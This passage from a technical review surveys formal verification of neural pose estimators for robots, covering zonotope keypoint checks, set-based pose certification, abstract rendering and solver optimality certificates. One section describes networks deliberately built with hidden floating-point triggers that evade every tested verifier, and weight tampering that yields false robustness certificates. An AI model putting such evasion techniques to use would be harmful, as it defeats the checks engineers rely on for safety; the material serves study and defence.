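| | One tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |
| Four, overlapping the aircraft | Full | 31.0% | 51.6% | 100% |
| | Half | 0% | 46.8% | 100% |
| | One fifth | 0% | 20.9% | 89.0% |
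| | One tenth | 0% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

With one object clear of the aircraft, the joint check certified 199 of the same 200 images at full tolerance, so most of the older method's failures there came from the separate allowances. With four overlapping objects, the joint check removed only some of the failures. At a tenth of the tolerance (1° and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m), the joint check also fails. Luo and Liu attribute the remaining gap to slack in the zonotope, although 100 samples can also miss a real violation.

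The percentages exclude seed images on which the network was outside the tolerance before anyone altered them. At a tenth of the tolerance, the network failed on 103 of the 200 unaltered seed images, and the verifier certified ten of the remaining 97, or 10.3%.

Joint limits also make the pose guarantee depend more on the approximate formula for δp. The formula restricts only six combinations of 46 keypoint coordinates, so it allows some large keypoint errors whose effects cancel. It is accurate only for small errors, so the effects of large ones may not cancel in the real PnP calculation. The earlier sampling test covered only errors within the separate allowances, so it does not rule this out. Luo and Liu's soundness proof is about the keypoints, and it supports the pose tolerance only as far as the formula is accurate.

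### How much the proofs cover

The altered images in these experiments differ little from the originals. The brightness shifts were 1 or 2 levels in 255, and the contrast changes were at most 1%, which is 2 levels for a pixel at 200. A cloud that covers the sun can change an outdoor image many times as much. In the joint check, widening the set of allowed changes from 1 level to 2 raised the average time from 33 to 66 seconds and, at a fifth of the tolerance, reduced the share of certified images from 72% to 64%.

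Random sampling found no violations at full tolerance either. For brightness, the proof probably adds little to that evidence, because the hull is a single line of images from slightly darker to slightly brighter, and 100 samples cover it closely. The proof adds more with four pasted objects, because the hull then has four dimensions and the samples are much sparser. At full tolerance, the joint check certified 97% of images when the four objects did not overlap the aircraft, but only about half when they did.

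Each certificate belongs to one seed image, and a robot will almost never see that image again. Certifying 200 photographs therefore guarantees little about the next frame unless it lies in one of the 200 hulls. Running the verifier on live frames would not solve this. The joint check is slow, taking 12 seconds per image in the easiest case and about four minutes with four overlapping objects. It also measures the tolerance from the true keypoints, which the robot does not have. On a live frame, a verifier could therefore prove only that the network's answer is stable, as Kouvaros and colleagues did, not that it is correct.

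### The network that runs on the robot

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds its results. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference by building networks with hidden triggers. A trigger is a small sum whose rounded result depends on the number format or the order of the additions, and it switches the network from normal behaviour to wrong answers. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics card processed them in batches of ten, but on only 0.11% when the same card processed them one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the trigger based on number format and the hardest one based on order.

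These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether rounding also matters for ordinary ones. The certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no certified test image that rounding could push into another class within the standard distance. It found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. This is probably because score gaps like the 0.1 between A's lowest score and B's highest in the two-pixel example are far larger than the rounding error of a typical 32-bit network, which computes with about seven digits of precision.

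Murray then tampered with the weights. Adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. This kind of tampering is a greater risk for a team that downloads its keypoint network than for one that trains its own, for which the risk is small.

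Engineers can close the gap in several ways. Murray computes a separate limit on the total rounding error and requires the network's margin to exceed that as well. The method certifies an image in milliseconds, but Murray tested it on fully connected classifiers, not convolutional keypoint networks. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier based on bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the exact order of operations, precision and rounding used in deployment. Meeting this condition is realistic for a robot with a fixed computer and software version, provided the computer always performs the operations in the same order. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

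Rounding is only one difference between the verified network and the robot's software. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that the field has prioritised fast algorithms over support from programming languages. In pose estimation, the software resizes and normalises each photograph before the network receives it, and Luo and colleagues note that the hull must be built from images already processed this way. If the robot later uses a different resizing routine, the proof is about different images from the ones its network receives.

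### Whether verification at this scale is useful

Verifiers now handle some very large networks. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report had seven tools and 25 sets of problems, and its largest network had 138 million parameters, about 200 times as many as the aircraft network of Luo and Liu. But parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, because the size of the input set matters as much. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network now common in computer vision, had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the people who proposed them had reduced the number of layers to make verification possible.

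Larger problems also make it harder to know whether a verifier is right. If no tool can find a counterexample, there is usually no independent way to check a claim that none exists. Two of the competition's problem sets are therefore artificial, with known answers. In one, every problem has a counterexample that standard searches are unlikely to find, so any tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

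Researchers in the field also have doubts. Johnson (2025), a co-author of the competition report, reviews the past decade of progress in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* He notes that verification now handles larger networks and a wider range of tasks, with case studies from autonomy to medicine, but asks whether this progress has been useful so far.

Kouvaros and colleagues' counterexamples showed where Boeing's network was fragile before anyone relied on it, which is useful even if the proofs cover little. They also suggest pairing verification with lighter checks while the system is running, in case networks grow too large to verify. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues instead compute how far a perception network's output can move when its input changes and pass that limit to the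 controller. The network then does not have to be nearly perfect, as long as the controller can tolerate its errors.

For pose estimation, the most serious limitation is that a hull around one photograph cannot describe a change of viewpoint. Another problem in the 2025 competition comes closer to covering such changes. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier checks both networks together and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range. The proof covers changes in the pose itself, and because the input set has only five dimensions, tools can attempt it with networks of up to 68 million parameters. But the proof holds only for images the generator can produce, and Luo and colleagues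 reject this approach partly because a flawed generator would bias the result. For targets of simple, known shape, an exact camera model can replace the generator, as described in "Computing every pose that could have produced the image".

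## Computing every pose that could have produced the image

Certifying an estimator over a region of poses requires a description of every image the camera could take from that region. If the target's shape is known, the pinhole formula provides this description by giving the position of each corner in the image at any pose. The same formula can be used in reverse to find all the poses consistent with a given image.

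Distance alone is enough to illustrate the idea. The docking panel spans 120/z pixels at a distance of z metres. If the robot measures 40 pixels, with an error of at most one pixel either way, the true width in the image is between 39 and 41 pixels, so the panel must be between 120/41 = 2.93 m and 120/39 = 3.08 m away. This argument depends on the one-pixel limit, the panel's width and the focal length, and needs no seed image or neural network. With the docking robot's tolerances on focal length and panel width, the range grows to about 2.90 to 3.10 m.

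There is no simple way to invert the formula when all six pose numbers are unknown, because each corner's position in the image depends on products of sines and cosines of three angles, followed by a division by depth. Ladner and colleagues therefore divide the region of possible poses into boxes and rule out as much of it as the image allows.

### Ruling out poses box by box

A box is a range for each of the six pose numbers. The method works on black-and-white images, in which a pixel is lit if the target covers any part of it. For each box, before the robot starts work, the software computes an area of the image that contains every pixel the target could light from any pose in the box. The area may include extra pixels, which makes the result less precise, but it must include every pixel the target could light. A grid of sample poses would not guarantee this, because a pose between two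 samples could light a pixel that neither of them does.

Rotation is the difficult part, because sines and cosines are curved. The software replaces each curve with a straight line and an error band. For an angle x between 30° and 90°, expressed in radians, it uses

sin x = 0.4851x + 0.2981, give or take 0.0602

cos x = −0.8402x + 1.3432, give or take 0.0374

The calculation uses the same six sliders throughout, like those of a zonotope, one for each pose number. Because one slider moves both the sine and the cosine of an angle, the result excludes impossible combinations, such as a high sine with a high cosine, except where the error bands allow them. The calculation gives a set of possible image positions for each corner. The software draws an outline around these sets and marks every pixel the outline touches. If the error bands are too wide compared with the corner movements they accompany,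 the software splits the box into smaller ones and tries again.

When an image arrives, the software discards a box if any lit pixel could not have been lit by the target from any pose in that box. Suppose the docking panel is centred in the image and its edges are 20 pixels from the centre. At distances between 3.6 and 4.0 m, the edges would be at most 17 pixels from the centre, so the software discards that box. A box from 2.0 to 2.4 m passes this check because the panel would cover all the lit pixels, but its edges would be at least 25 pixels from the centre, where the image is dark. The software therefore also checks for lit pixels in the area where each corner could be.

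It then trims the remaining boxes. Take the box from 2.8 to 3.2 m and write the distance as z = 3 + 0.2s, where the slider s runs from −1 to 1. Within this box the width 120/z always lies between 40 − 8s/3 and 40.2 − 8s/3. The measured width is between 39 and 41 pixels, so two conditions follow:

40 − 8s/3 ≤ 41, which gives s ≥ −0.375

40.2 − 8s/3 ≥ 39, which gives s ≤ 0.45

The distance is therefore between 2.925 and 3.09 m. This range is slightly wider than the exact one and, because of the error band, can never be narrower.

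Each corner constrains the same six pose parameters, and the true pose must satisfy all the constraints at once. The image does not show exactly where a corner is, so its constraints must allow for every lit pixel that could contain it. A corner must lie on the boundary of the lit area, which excludes the pixels inside. If noise may have lit as many as τ extra pixels, the software keeps the τ outermost pixels as candidates, along with the boundary of the remaining lit area.

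The certified estimate is the union of all the trimmed boxes. If a symmetric target looks the same from two distant poses, both stay in the set, so the method does not need δ-identifiability. If no pose in the region fits the image, the set can be empty, which means that one of the assumptions has failed.

### How much of the region is left

Ladner and colleagues simulated a 200 × 200 pixel camera facing a runway and drew 100 random poses from a landing approach. They tried three kinds of marking.

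| Marking | Boxes | Preparation | Boxes left after discarding | Volume left after discarding | Volume left after trimming | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 1.86 h | 41.6 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.81 s |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 0.53 h | 28.5 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.10 s |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 0.17 h | 30.8 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.10 s |

The set contained the true pose every time. The theorem guarantees this for images that obey the model, so the test mainly checks the code. The volumes varied widely. For the number 30, the standard deviation was 0.41%, more than twice the average of 0.16%. Since a volume cannot be negative, a few images must have produced much larger sets than the rest. Distant poses are the likely cause, because they are harder to tell apart.

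The team also tested real images, using 138 recordings of a slow-vehicle sign from an event camera, which registers brightness changes at each pixel and so shows mainly edges. The region covered positions in a cube one metre on each side, starting half a metre from the camera, with two of the angles limited to ±5° and the third to ±15°. All 138 sets contained the true pose, as measured by motion capture. On average, 5.54% of the region's volume remained for raw images and 1.17% after simple noise removal.

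The sets are wider than these percentages suggest. The caption of the simulation results calls the quantity the volume of the certified position estimate, which suggests that it covers three axes. In that case, a set that shrinks evenly to 1.17% of its original volume still spans 23% of the range on each axis, or 23 cm of the one-metre cube. If the volume covers all six pose numbers, the set spans 48% of each range, or 48 cm and almost 5° of a 10° range. For raw images, the widths are 38 cm if the volume covers three axes and 62 cm if it covers all six pose numbers.

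Real sets do not shrink equally in every direction. Ladner and colleagues describe them as cones, so they are probably narrower than these figures across the line of sight and longer along it. A controller needs the set's width in each direction, which its volume does not provide.

The method is also slow. The simulated cases took two to three seconds per image on a laptop processor, almost all of it spent on trimming. For the stripes, the time rose from 1.5 seconds at 100 × 100 pixels to 4.5 seconds at 500 × 500. An airliner on approach covers roughly 140 metres in two seconds. Because the set describes where the aircraft was when the camera took the image, the controller must enlarge it to cover every way the aircraft could have moved since. Rewriting the MATLAB code in a faster language or running it on a graphics processor should reduce the delay.

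Extra information can shrink the set. If the camera sees two targets a known distance apart, the true pose must lie in both cones, which cross at an angle. Motion helps in a similar way. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) represents pose uncertainty with polytopes, shapes bounded by flat faces, for robots that build a map while locating themselves in it. Its limits on measurement error come from conformal prediction, so the polytopes contain the true pose with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

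### A fast estimator with one bound for the whole region

Santa Cruz and colleagues do most of the computation in advance. They train an ordinary network to estimate the pose and compute a single error bound for the whole region, so the robot only has to run the network. On a desktop graphics card, a batch of 27 evaluations took about 4 milliseconds.

The approach grew out of work on aircraft landing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, used the fact that a perspective camera model is mixed monotone, meaning that increasing any one input always moves the output in the same direction. For example, a point's sideways pixel position f · X / Z rises with X and, when X is positive, falls with Z. If f = 600 pixels, X is between 0.09 and 0.11 m, and Z is between 2.9 and 3.1 m, the minimum is 600 ×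 0.09 / 3.1 = 17.4 pixels and the maximum is 600 × 0.11 / 2.9 = 22.8 pixels. These two evaluations bound the pixel position for every combination of X and Z in those ranges.

The newer method starts with a geometric generative model, a program that takes a pose and produces the image of the target. It has layers like a neural network, but its weights come from the focal length, the image size and the coordinates of the target's corners, so it needs no training. The first layers project each corner into the image. For every pixel and every edge of a polygon, the next layer computes a number whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. A pixel inside a convex polygon is on the same side of every edge, so its numbers all have the same sign. The network tests this by checking whether the sum of their absolute values equals the absolute value of their sum. For a triangle, the numbers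 3, 5 and 2 give 10 and 10, so the pixel is inside. The numbers 3, 5 and −2 give 10 and 6, so it is outside. The last layers combine the polygons, for example by cutting one out of another.

At 640 × 480 pixels, the largest layer has about 6 million nodes for the slow-vehicle sign (9 corners) and about 47 million for a set of runway markings (76 corners).

The generator then produces training images for the estimator and test images for a grid of poses. The resulting bound is

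error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

- L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the pose changes. The distance between two black-and-white images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ.
- L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes as the image changes.
- η is the farthest any pose in the region can be from the nearest test pose.
- δ is the farthest apart that two poses with identical images can be.
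- ε is the largest error on the test poses.

Most of the formula follows from comparing the true pose with the nearest test pose. The two poses differ by at most η, so their images differ by at most L₁η and the two estimates by at most L₁L₂η. The estimate at the test pose is wrong by at most ε. Adding these two errors to the distance between the poses gives a bound of η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε, and Santa Cruz and colleagues add δ to η to allow for poses that look identical. If noise changes up to n pixels, the bound grows by L₂√n, which is 10L₂ for a hundred pixels.

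In six dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is a Euclidean distance of 1.22 steps from the nearest grid point, so η should be 1.22 times the step. Halving the step multiplies the number of test poses by 64.

One version of the paper applies the formula to the slow-vehicle sign. With η = 0.01, L₁L₂ = 6.45, ε = 0.84 and δ left out, the bound is 0.91. Almost all of this is ε, the worst error on the test grid, and the rest of the formula adds less than a tenth. On a million random poses, the average error was 0.18 and the largest was below 0.85.

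The bounds for separate axes were 0.47 for x, 0.83 for distance and 0.16 radians (9°) for each angle. The region covered x from −0.2 to 0.2 m and distances from 1 to 3.5 m. If the x and distance bounds are also in metres, a program that ignored the image and always answered x = 0 would have a better guarantee for x, because its error could not exceed 0.2 m. The network's bound for distance is an improvement, because always answering 2.25 m could be wrong by up to 1.25 m.

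A later comparison with standard geometric solvers used 10,000 poses around a model of runway markings measuring 0.3 by 0.1 m. The certified network gave an answer for every pose, with a median position error of 128 mm, a worst position error of 1.61 m and a worst rotation error of 17.8°. Its certified bounds were 3.6% above the worst position error on the test grid and 28.6% above the worst rotation error. One of the PnP methods, combined with RANSAC, solved 89% of the poses, with a median position error of 23 mm and a worst of 1.42 m. The certified network's median error was more than five times as large, but its error bound applies to every pose.

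### Whether the bound is a proof

The formula depends on L₁, but no finite L₁ holds for every pair of poses when the image is black and white. As the camera moves, such an image stays the same until an edge crosses a pixel, then jumps. Suppose the docking panel is 3 m away and 40 pixels wide, with both sides about to cross a column of pixels. Moving the camera sideways by 5 mm, or one pixel, switches 80 pixels, so the image changes by √80 ≈ 8.9, a rate of about 1,800 per metre. A movement of 0.01 mm that carries the sides across the same columns also switches 80 pixels, a rate of about 890,000 per metre, and smaller movements give higher rates without limit.

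The same difficulty affects the method's target detector, which decides whether the target is in the image. It samples poses less than 1/L₁ apart, on the reasoning that neighbouring images then differ by less than one pixel and so must be identical. This cannot be true everywhere, because a camera could then cross the whole region in steps shorter than 1/L₁ without the image changing. Every pose would produce the same image, and no estimator could work.

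A Lipschitz constant does exist in weaker senses. Comparing images only at poses at least one grid step apart gives a finite rate of change, but it does not cover the jumps between grid points. A model in which each pixel's brightness is proportional to how much of the pixel the target covers has a true Lipschitz constant, but converting its output to black and white brings the jumps back.

The bound can be repaired without L₁. If no more than N pixels can differ between any pose and its nearest test pose, the same argument gives

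error ≤ L₂√N + η + ε

For the panel at 3 m, N is 80 if the camera moves only sideways and is never more than 5 mm from a test pose. A general proof would need a sound count of this kind for all six axes and every part of the region. Without one, the published figure is strong evidence from a dense grid of tests, but the error could still be larger between the test poses.

The sampled estimate of zero for δ is a smaller problem, because the comparison with the nearest test pose does not use δ. If two distant poses produce the same image, the estimator must be badly wrong about at least one of them, and a sound argument will already include that error through the other terms. Underestimating δ, unlike underestimating L₁, therefore does not invalidate the bound.

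Ladner and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't need to know how fast the image changes. The positions of the corners vary smoothly with the pose, so the software encloses those positions first, then works out which pixels could be lit.

### What the target and the image must be like

Both methods require a target made of polygons with exactly known dimensions, and the whole target must be in view. They suit road signs, runway markings and docking panels, but not a person or a crumpled parcel. Ladner and colleagues point out that their sets can also include uncertainty in the target's shape, which would cover manufacturing tolerances but would also make the resulting set of poses larger.

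The image must be black and white, so the guarantee doesn't cover the software that decides which pixels are lit. For the real sign images, Santa Cruz and colleagues collected events over 100-millisecond windows, averaged ten of these frames, applied an automatic brightness threshold and deleted small specks. If the windows are consecutive, each image combines one second of camera motion, but the model assumes that it shows a single pose.

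The estimated distance also depends on the rule for lighting a pixel. Ladner and colleagues light a pixel if the target touches any part of it, while Santa Cruz and colleagues test a single point. A panel 40 pixels wide will usually light 41 columns under the touching rule and 40 under the single-point rule. At 3 m, that one column changes the estimated distance by about 75 mm, so the rule in the model has to match the actual sensor's behaviour.

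The noise budget is the maximum number of wrong pixels the certificate allows. For the real sign images, Ladner and colleagues set it by experiment at 1% of the image, or 3,072 pixels. The proof does not guarantee that the next image will stay within that limit. Errors in the camera model also count toward the budget. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared generated images of the sign with real ones, corners were up to about 3 pixels out of place at 640 × 480. For the docking panel at 3 m, a sideways shift of 3 pixels changes 240 pixels before any sensor noise. At low resolution the discrepancy fell below one pixel, but each pixel covers a larger part of the scene.

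Ladner and colleagues assume that the camera always detects the target's edges, so missing pixels are more dangerous to their method than extra ones. If mud hides the outer three columns of the docking panel at 3 m, the robot measures 37 pixels, and the same one-pixel allowance gives a distance between 3.16 and 3.33 m. This range looks as precise as a correct one, but it excludes the true distance. Simple noise removal can cause the same failure if it deletes a faint corner, so the 1.17% figure for cleaned images also depends on cleaning never removing part of the target.

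Santa Cruz and colleagues' method counts a missing pixel against the budget in the same way as an extra one. The 120 pixels hidden by the mud would add about 11 times L₂ to the bound, and the guarantee would still apply if the budget allowed for that many.

Other objects in view are a further problem because their pixels look like noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the region of poses into cells and, for each cell, build a mask of all the pixels that the target could light from there. They then run the detector on each masked image. If no clutter falls inside the mask for the true cell, the method returns one pose with the usual bound. If some clutter falls inside but stays within the noise budget, the method returns a list of candidates, one of which is within the bound. They tested this with 27 cells on 1,320 event-camera frames of the runway model among other objects. The masks come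 from sampled poses spaced by 1/L₁, so they share the gap in the proof. The enclosures of Ladner and colleagues could provide masks without that gap.

### Richer scenes

A few polygons cannot describe a street or the interior of a warehouse. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to detailed 3D scenes. It takes a continuous range of camera poses, and optionally a range of changes to the scene, and computes limits on every image a renderer could produce from them. A verifier can then pass that set of images through a network, such as a pose estimator, and look for regions where the output is reliably correct. The set covers changes of viewpoint, which a hull around one photograph does not.

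An earlier paper with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering* (2025), shows how this works for Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as thousands or millions of soft coloured blobs. To render an image, the software moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, and blends the blobs at each pixel in order of depth. When the camera pose is a range, the result of each step is also a range. The output is two images, one with the lowest possible value of every pixel and one with the highest.

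These limits are loose because the depth order of the blobs is uncertain. If a red blob is between 2.9 and 3.1 m away and a blue one between 3.0 and 3.2 m, either could be in front. Limits that allow for both orders let the pixel be anything from red to blue, even though most poses in the range may put the red blob in front. With more overlapping blobs, there are more possible orders and the two images differ more. *Abstract Rendering* introduces techniques to tighten the limits, with settings that trade memory for computing time.

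A certificate of this kind covers images from the renderer. Engineers usually build a splat scene from photographs, so it includes the lighting and parked cars from the day the photographs were taken. The certificate applies to a real camera image only if the image lies between the two computed images at every pixel, and a shadow that has moved since then can be enough to break that condition.

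## Checking that the geometric solver found the best fit

Unlike the whole-image methods in the previous section, keypoint pipelines rely on a geometric solver, which can fail even when the keypoints are good. Luo and colleagues' formula for converting keypoint errors into pose errors assumes that PnP finds the pose with the lowest reprojection error. An optimality certificate proves that a particular answer has the lowest reprojection error, but not that it is close to the true pose.

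### Why a solver can stop at the wrong pose

In a convex problem, the average of any two allowed answers is also allowed, and its error is at most the average of their errors. A solver that keeps reducing the error therefore reaches the minimum from any starting point. Pose problems are not convex, because the average of two rotation matrices is usually not a rotation. For example, averaging the matrices for 0° and 180° about an axis gives a matrix that projects every point onto that axis.

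Downhill solvers can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a distant pose fits better. In *Following a Unique Path*, Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot (2026) simulated a stereo camera and started a standard solver from random poses. The solver stopped at a local minimum in 28% of runs with the object 3 m away and in 7% at 10 m, even though every point was correctly matched.

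False matches, or outliers, create more local minima. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) limits their influence with truncated least squares, which gives each match a penalty of (error/β)², capped at 1, where β is a noise limit. Suppose β is 0.1 m and five matched points imply that the docking panel is 2.98, 3.00, 3.02, 4.00 and 4.02 m away, where the last two are false matches. At 3.00 m, the true matches add 0.08 to the penalty and the false ones add 1 each, for a total of 2.08. At 4.01 m the total is 3.02, but a small step either way increases it, so a solver that starts near 4 m stays there.

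### Proving that no other pose fits better

A proof of optimality needs a lower bound, a number that no pose's cost can be below. In this example, no distance is within 0.1 m of more than three measurements, so at least two measurements always add 1 each and the total cost is at least 2. The gap is the candidate's cost minus the lower bound, divided by the candidate's cost.

| Candidate | Cost | Lower bound | Gap |
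|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 2.08 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 4.01 m | 3.02 | 2 | 34% |

The best possible cost is therefore at most 3.8% below the 3.00 m candidate's cost. Proving a lower bound of 2.08 would show that this candidate is optimal.

For a full pose, the bound usually comes from a semidefinite relaxation. The method lists the unknowns in a column x and writes the cost and constraints as sums of products of pairs of unknowns. It then replaces x with the matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains all those products, so the cost and constraints become linear in X. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀXz ≥ 0 for every column of numbers z, and has rank 1, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only part that is not convex. The relaxed problem allows every valid pose, along with some matrices that correspond to no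 pose, so its minimum cannot be higher than the original minimum.

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ must each be +1 or −1, like the labels TEASER uses to mark matches as true or false, the minimum of x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is −1, because at least two signs must agree. The relaxation treats the three products as separate numbers a, b and c. Setting z = (1, 1, 1) in the semidefinite condition gives 3 + 2(a + b + c) ≥ 0, so the sum is at least −1.5, and a = b = c = −0.5 reaches that value. The lower bound is therefore −1.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 even for the best choice of signs.

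A gap does not prove that a candidate is wrong, because the relaxation may be loose. A relaxation is tight when its minimum equals the original problem's minimum, and loose when its minimum is lower. Researchers tighten relaxations by adding redundant constraints, which hold for every real answer but exclude some of the extra matrices that the relaxation allows. In this example, a + b + c ≥ −1 is such a constraint, and adding it raises the bound to −1. Yang and Pavone use similar relaxations to bound the error of their statistical pose sets (see "Bounding the error from labelled calibration images").

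In practice, software accepts any answer whose gap is below a tolerance, but two answers with a small difference in cost can have very different poses. Yang and colleagues used a tolerance of 3% when matching scans of rooms. If a third false match in the example implied 4.01 m, the cost would be 3.08 at 3.00 m and 3.02 at 4.01 m. With a lower bound of 3.02, the gaps would be 1.9% and zero, so both answers would pass even though they are a metre apart.

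A pose graph links many robot poses through measurements of their relative positions. In *Global Optimality of Pose Graph Optimization*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that if the noise is below an explicit limit, a defined region around the best solution contains no other local minimum. Engineers can check the noise condition in advance.

### Certifying fast enough for a robot

Solving the relaxation directly is slow. In TEASER's rotation step, a problem with 100 measurements took a commercial solver about 20 minutes. The faster version, TEASER++, finds a candidate with a quick heuristic and then tries to prove that it is optimal.

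The proof consists of one multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint's matrix by its multiplier and adding the results to the cost matrix gives a certificate matrix H. For every allowed x, xᵀHx differs from the cost by the same constant. If H is positive semidefinite, xᵀHx is never negative, so any allowed x for which it equals zero has the lowest cost.

When only one set of multipliers makes xᵀHx zero at the candidate, software can find it by solving linear equations. With redundant constraints, infinitely many sets satisfy the equations, a problem called degeneracy, and many of them may give an H that is not positive semidefinite. The usual remedy was to solve the whole relaxation.

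Holmes and colleagues' Central-Path Certifier avoids the problem of non-unique multipliers. Solvers for semidefinite problems often add a penalty that keeps X away from the edge of the allowed region, then gradually weaken the penalty. The solutions at each penalty strength form the central path, and the multipliers are unique at every point on it. The certifier adds a small amount to the diagonal of the candidate's matrix, moves to a nearby point on the path, and follows the path back towards the candidate until the multipliers pass the test. If the candidate is not optimal, the path leads away from it and the certifier stops without certifying it.

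Holmes and colleagues also use the certifier to check which matches to accept. Their method links two matches if the distance between the two points is about the same in both scans, then looks for the most strongly linked group. With 200 matches and nearly 20,000 constraints, certification took about 100 milliseconds, 100 to 1,000 times faster than Mosek, a leading commercial solver. For the small problem of finding the pose from accepted matches, it took about 1 millisecond, roughly five times faster than Mosek. In 842 simulated trials with a known optimum, the certifier never certified an answer worse than that optimum.

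On recordings from a drone's stereo camera, the method certified about 94% of the match selections and every pose. Certifying a selection took 0.35 to 0.98 seconds on average, and failed attempts took 2 to 4.6 seconds. This is too slow for a robot that must react to every frame, but could suit one that checks its position occasionally.

### Optimal, certified and wrong

Suppose the docking panel has a printed border 0.15 m wide inside its 0.2 m outline, and the network detects the border's corners instead of the panel's. At 3 m the border is 30 pixels wide, so PnP places the panel at 120/30 = 4 m. That pose fits the four corners with zero reprojection error. No pose can have a lower error, so the answer is optimal and the certificate is valid, but the distance is wrong by a metre. The estimate stays a third too large as the robot approaches. The robot begins to brake when the estimate is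 0.5 m, but by then it is 0.375 m away and needs 0.4 m to stop.

Real data produces similar failures. When Yang and colleagues matched indoor scans, some certified answers were wrong by about 90° or 180°, which they attribute to symmetries in the rooms. For scans of a hotel shower, the solver chose an alignment that was off by 180°, which 57 matches agreed with, while only three agreed with the true alignment.

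The settings also affect what counts as the best fit. Holmes and colleagues describe their certified matches as "certified to be correct", but one of their own tests contradicts this. Half of the 100 matches in that test were false, yet the global optimum accepted all 100 when they made the method at least 30 times more permissive than the actual noise justified. The results were best when the assumed noise was between half and twice the true value, but engineers often do not know the true value.

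Systematic measurement errors have the same effect. *A Tutorial on Infrastructure Self-Calibration for Radio-Based Indoor Positioning* (2026) reports cases in which biased distance measurements gave the worse layout the lower objective value.

### When the best fit is also close to the true pose

Yang and colleagues give conditions under which TEASER's answer is near the true pose. TEASER aligns two sets of 3D points, such as a lidar scan and a model, so it does not replace PnP for a single camera image. It subtracts pairs of points to cancel the translation and uses the lengths of the differences, which do not depend on rotation, to find the scale. It then solves for rotation, followed by translation.

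TEASER needs only three true matches that are not in a line to recover the exact pose if the true matches have no noise and the false ones are random, because random false matches are almost never consistent with one another. If the false matches are arranged in the worst possible way, the true ones must outnumber them by at least three. Both results also require that the matches TEASER accepts fit exactly and that the rotation step has a valid certificate.

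With noisy measurements, the error bounds require at least four true matches that do not lie in one plane. The true matches must also belong to the largest consistent group at each step, and the next-largest group must be sufficiently smaller. If the rotation certificate is also valid, the position error is at most (9 + 3√3)β, or about 14 times the noise limit. The rotation bound tightens as the point set grows relative to the noise, and loosens as the points approach a plane.

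The theorem therefore does not cover the docking panel, whose corners all lie in one plane. The bound can also be loose: with the 5 cm noise limit that Yang and colleagues used for room scans, it is 71 cm, more than twice the 30 cm error at which they counted a match as failed. They offer tighter bounds that take longer to compute. The theorem also requires the true matches to form the largest group, which they did not in the hotel shower. A robot can check the rotation certificate but not this condition, because it does not know which matches are true.

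Other work bounds lidar alignment errors without relying on optimality. *Formally Correct Deep Perception For Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tabuada and Gharesifard, 2025) describes PASTA, which gives worst-case bounds but requires a convex environment, such as a rectangular room with no obstacles. PASTA's successor, *PESTO* (Yamamoto, Marchi and Tabuada, 2026), handles scans that overlap only partly. Its bound assumes that the four point pairs used to compute the alignment are correct to within a known noise limit, and users must judge whether this assumption is reasonable.

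### Checking the pose against the sensor data

A robot with a depth sensor could catch the border error, because the sensor would measure points 3 m away while the estimate put the panel at 4 m. *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) turns this comparison into a certificate for the whole pipeline, including the network. Its system, C-3PO, detects keypoints in a depth scan of an object and shifts them until the object's 3D model, placed at the resulting pose, fits the scan. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) makes this correction less sensitive to outliers.

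The system then checks that every scanned point is close to the surface of the placed model and that the scan shows enough of the object to determine its pose. If the scan covers only the middle of the docking panel, for example, the model can slide sideways and still cover every scanned point. The system therefore requires scanned points near certain groups of keypoints, such as those on a mug's handle.

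If both checks pass, every point on the estimated surface is within a fixed distance of the true surface, and every point on the true surface is within the same distance of the estimated one. That distance is the fit threshold plus the sensor's noise limit, so a threshold of 10 mm and a noise limit of 2 mm give a bound of 12 mm. The bound covers only the distance between surfaces, so turning a plain square panel by 90° counts as no error.

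Talak and colleagues tested the checks on objects that are ambiguous from some angles. They counted a pose as correct if the average distance between the surfaces was less than 5% of the object's diameter, or 2 cm for the cracker box.

| Object | Correct, all outputs | Correct, fit check passed | Correct, both passed | Share that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 78% | 100% | 32% |
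| Mug | 68% | 83% | 100% | 22% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 69% | 100% | 42% |

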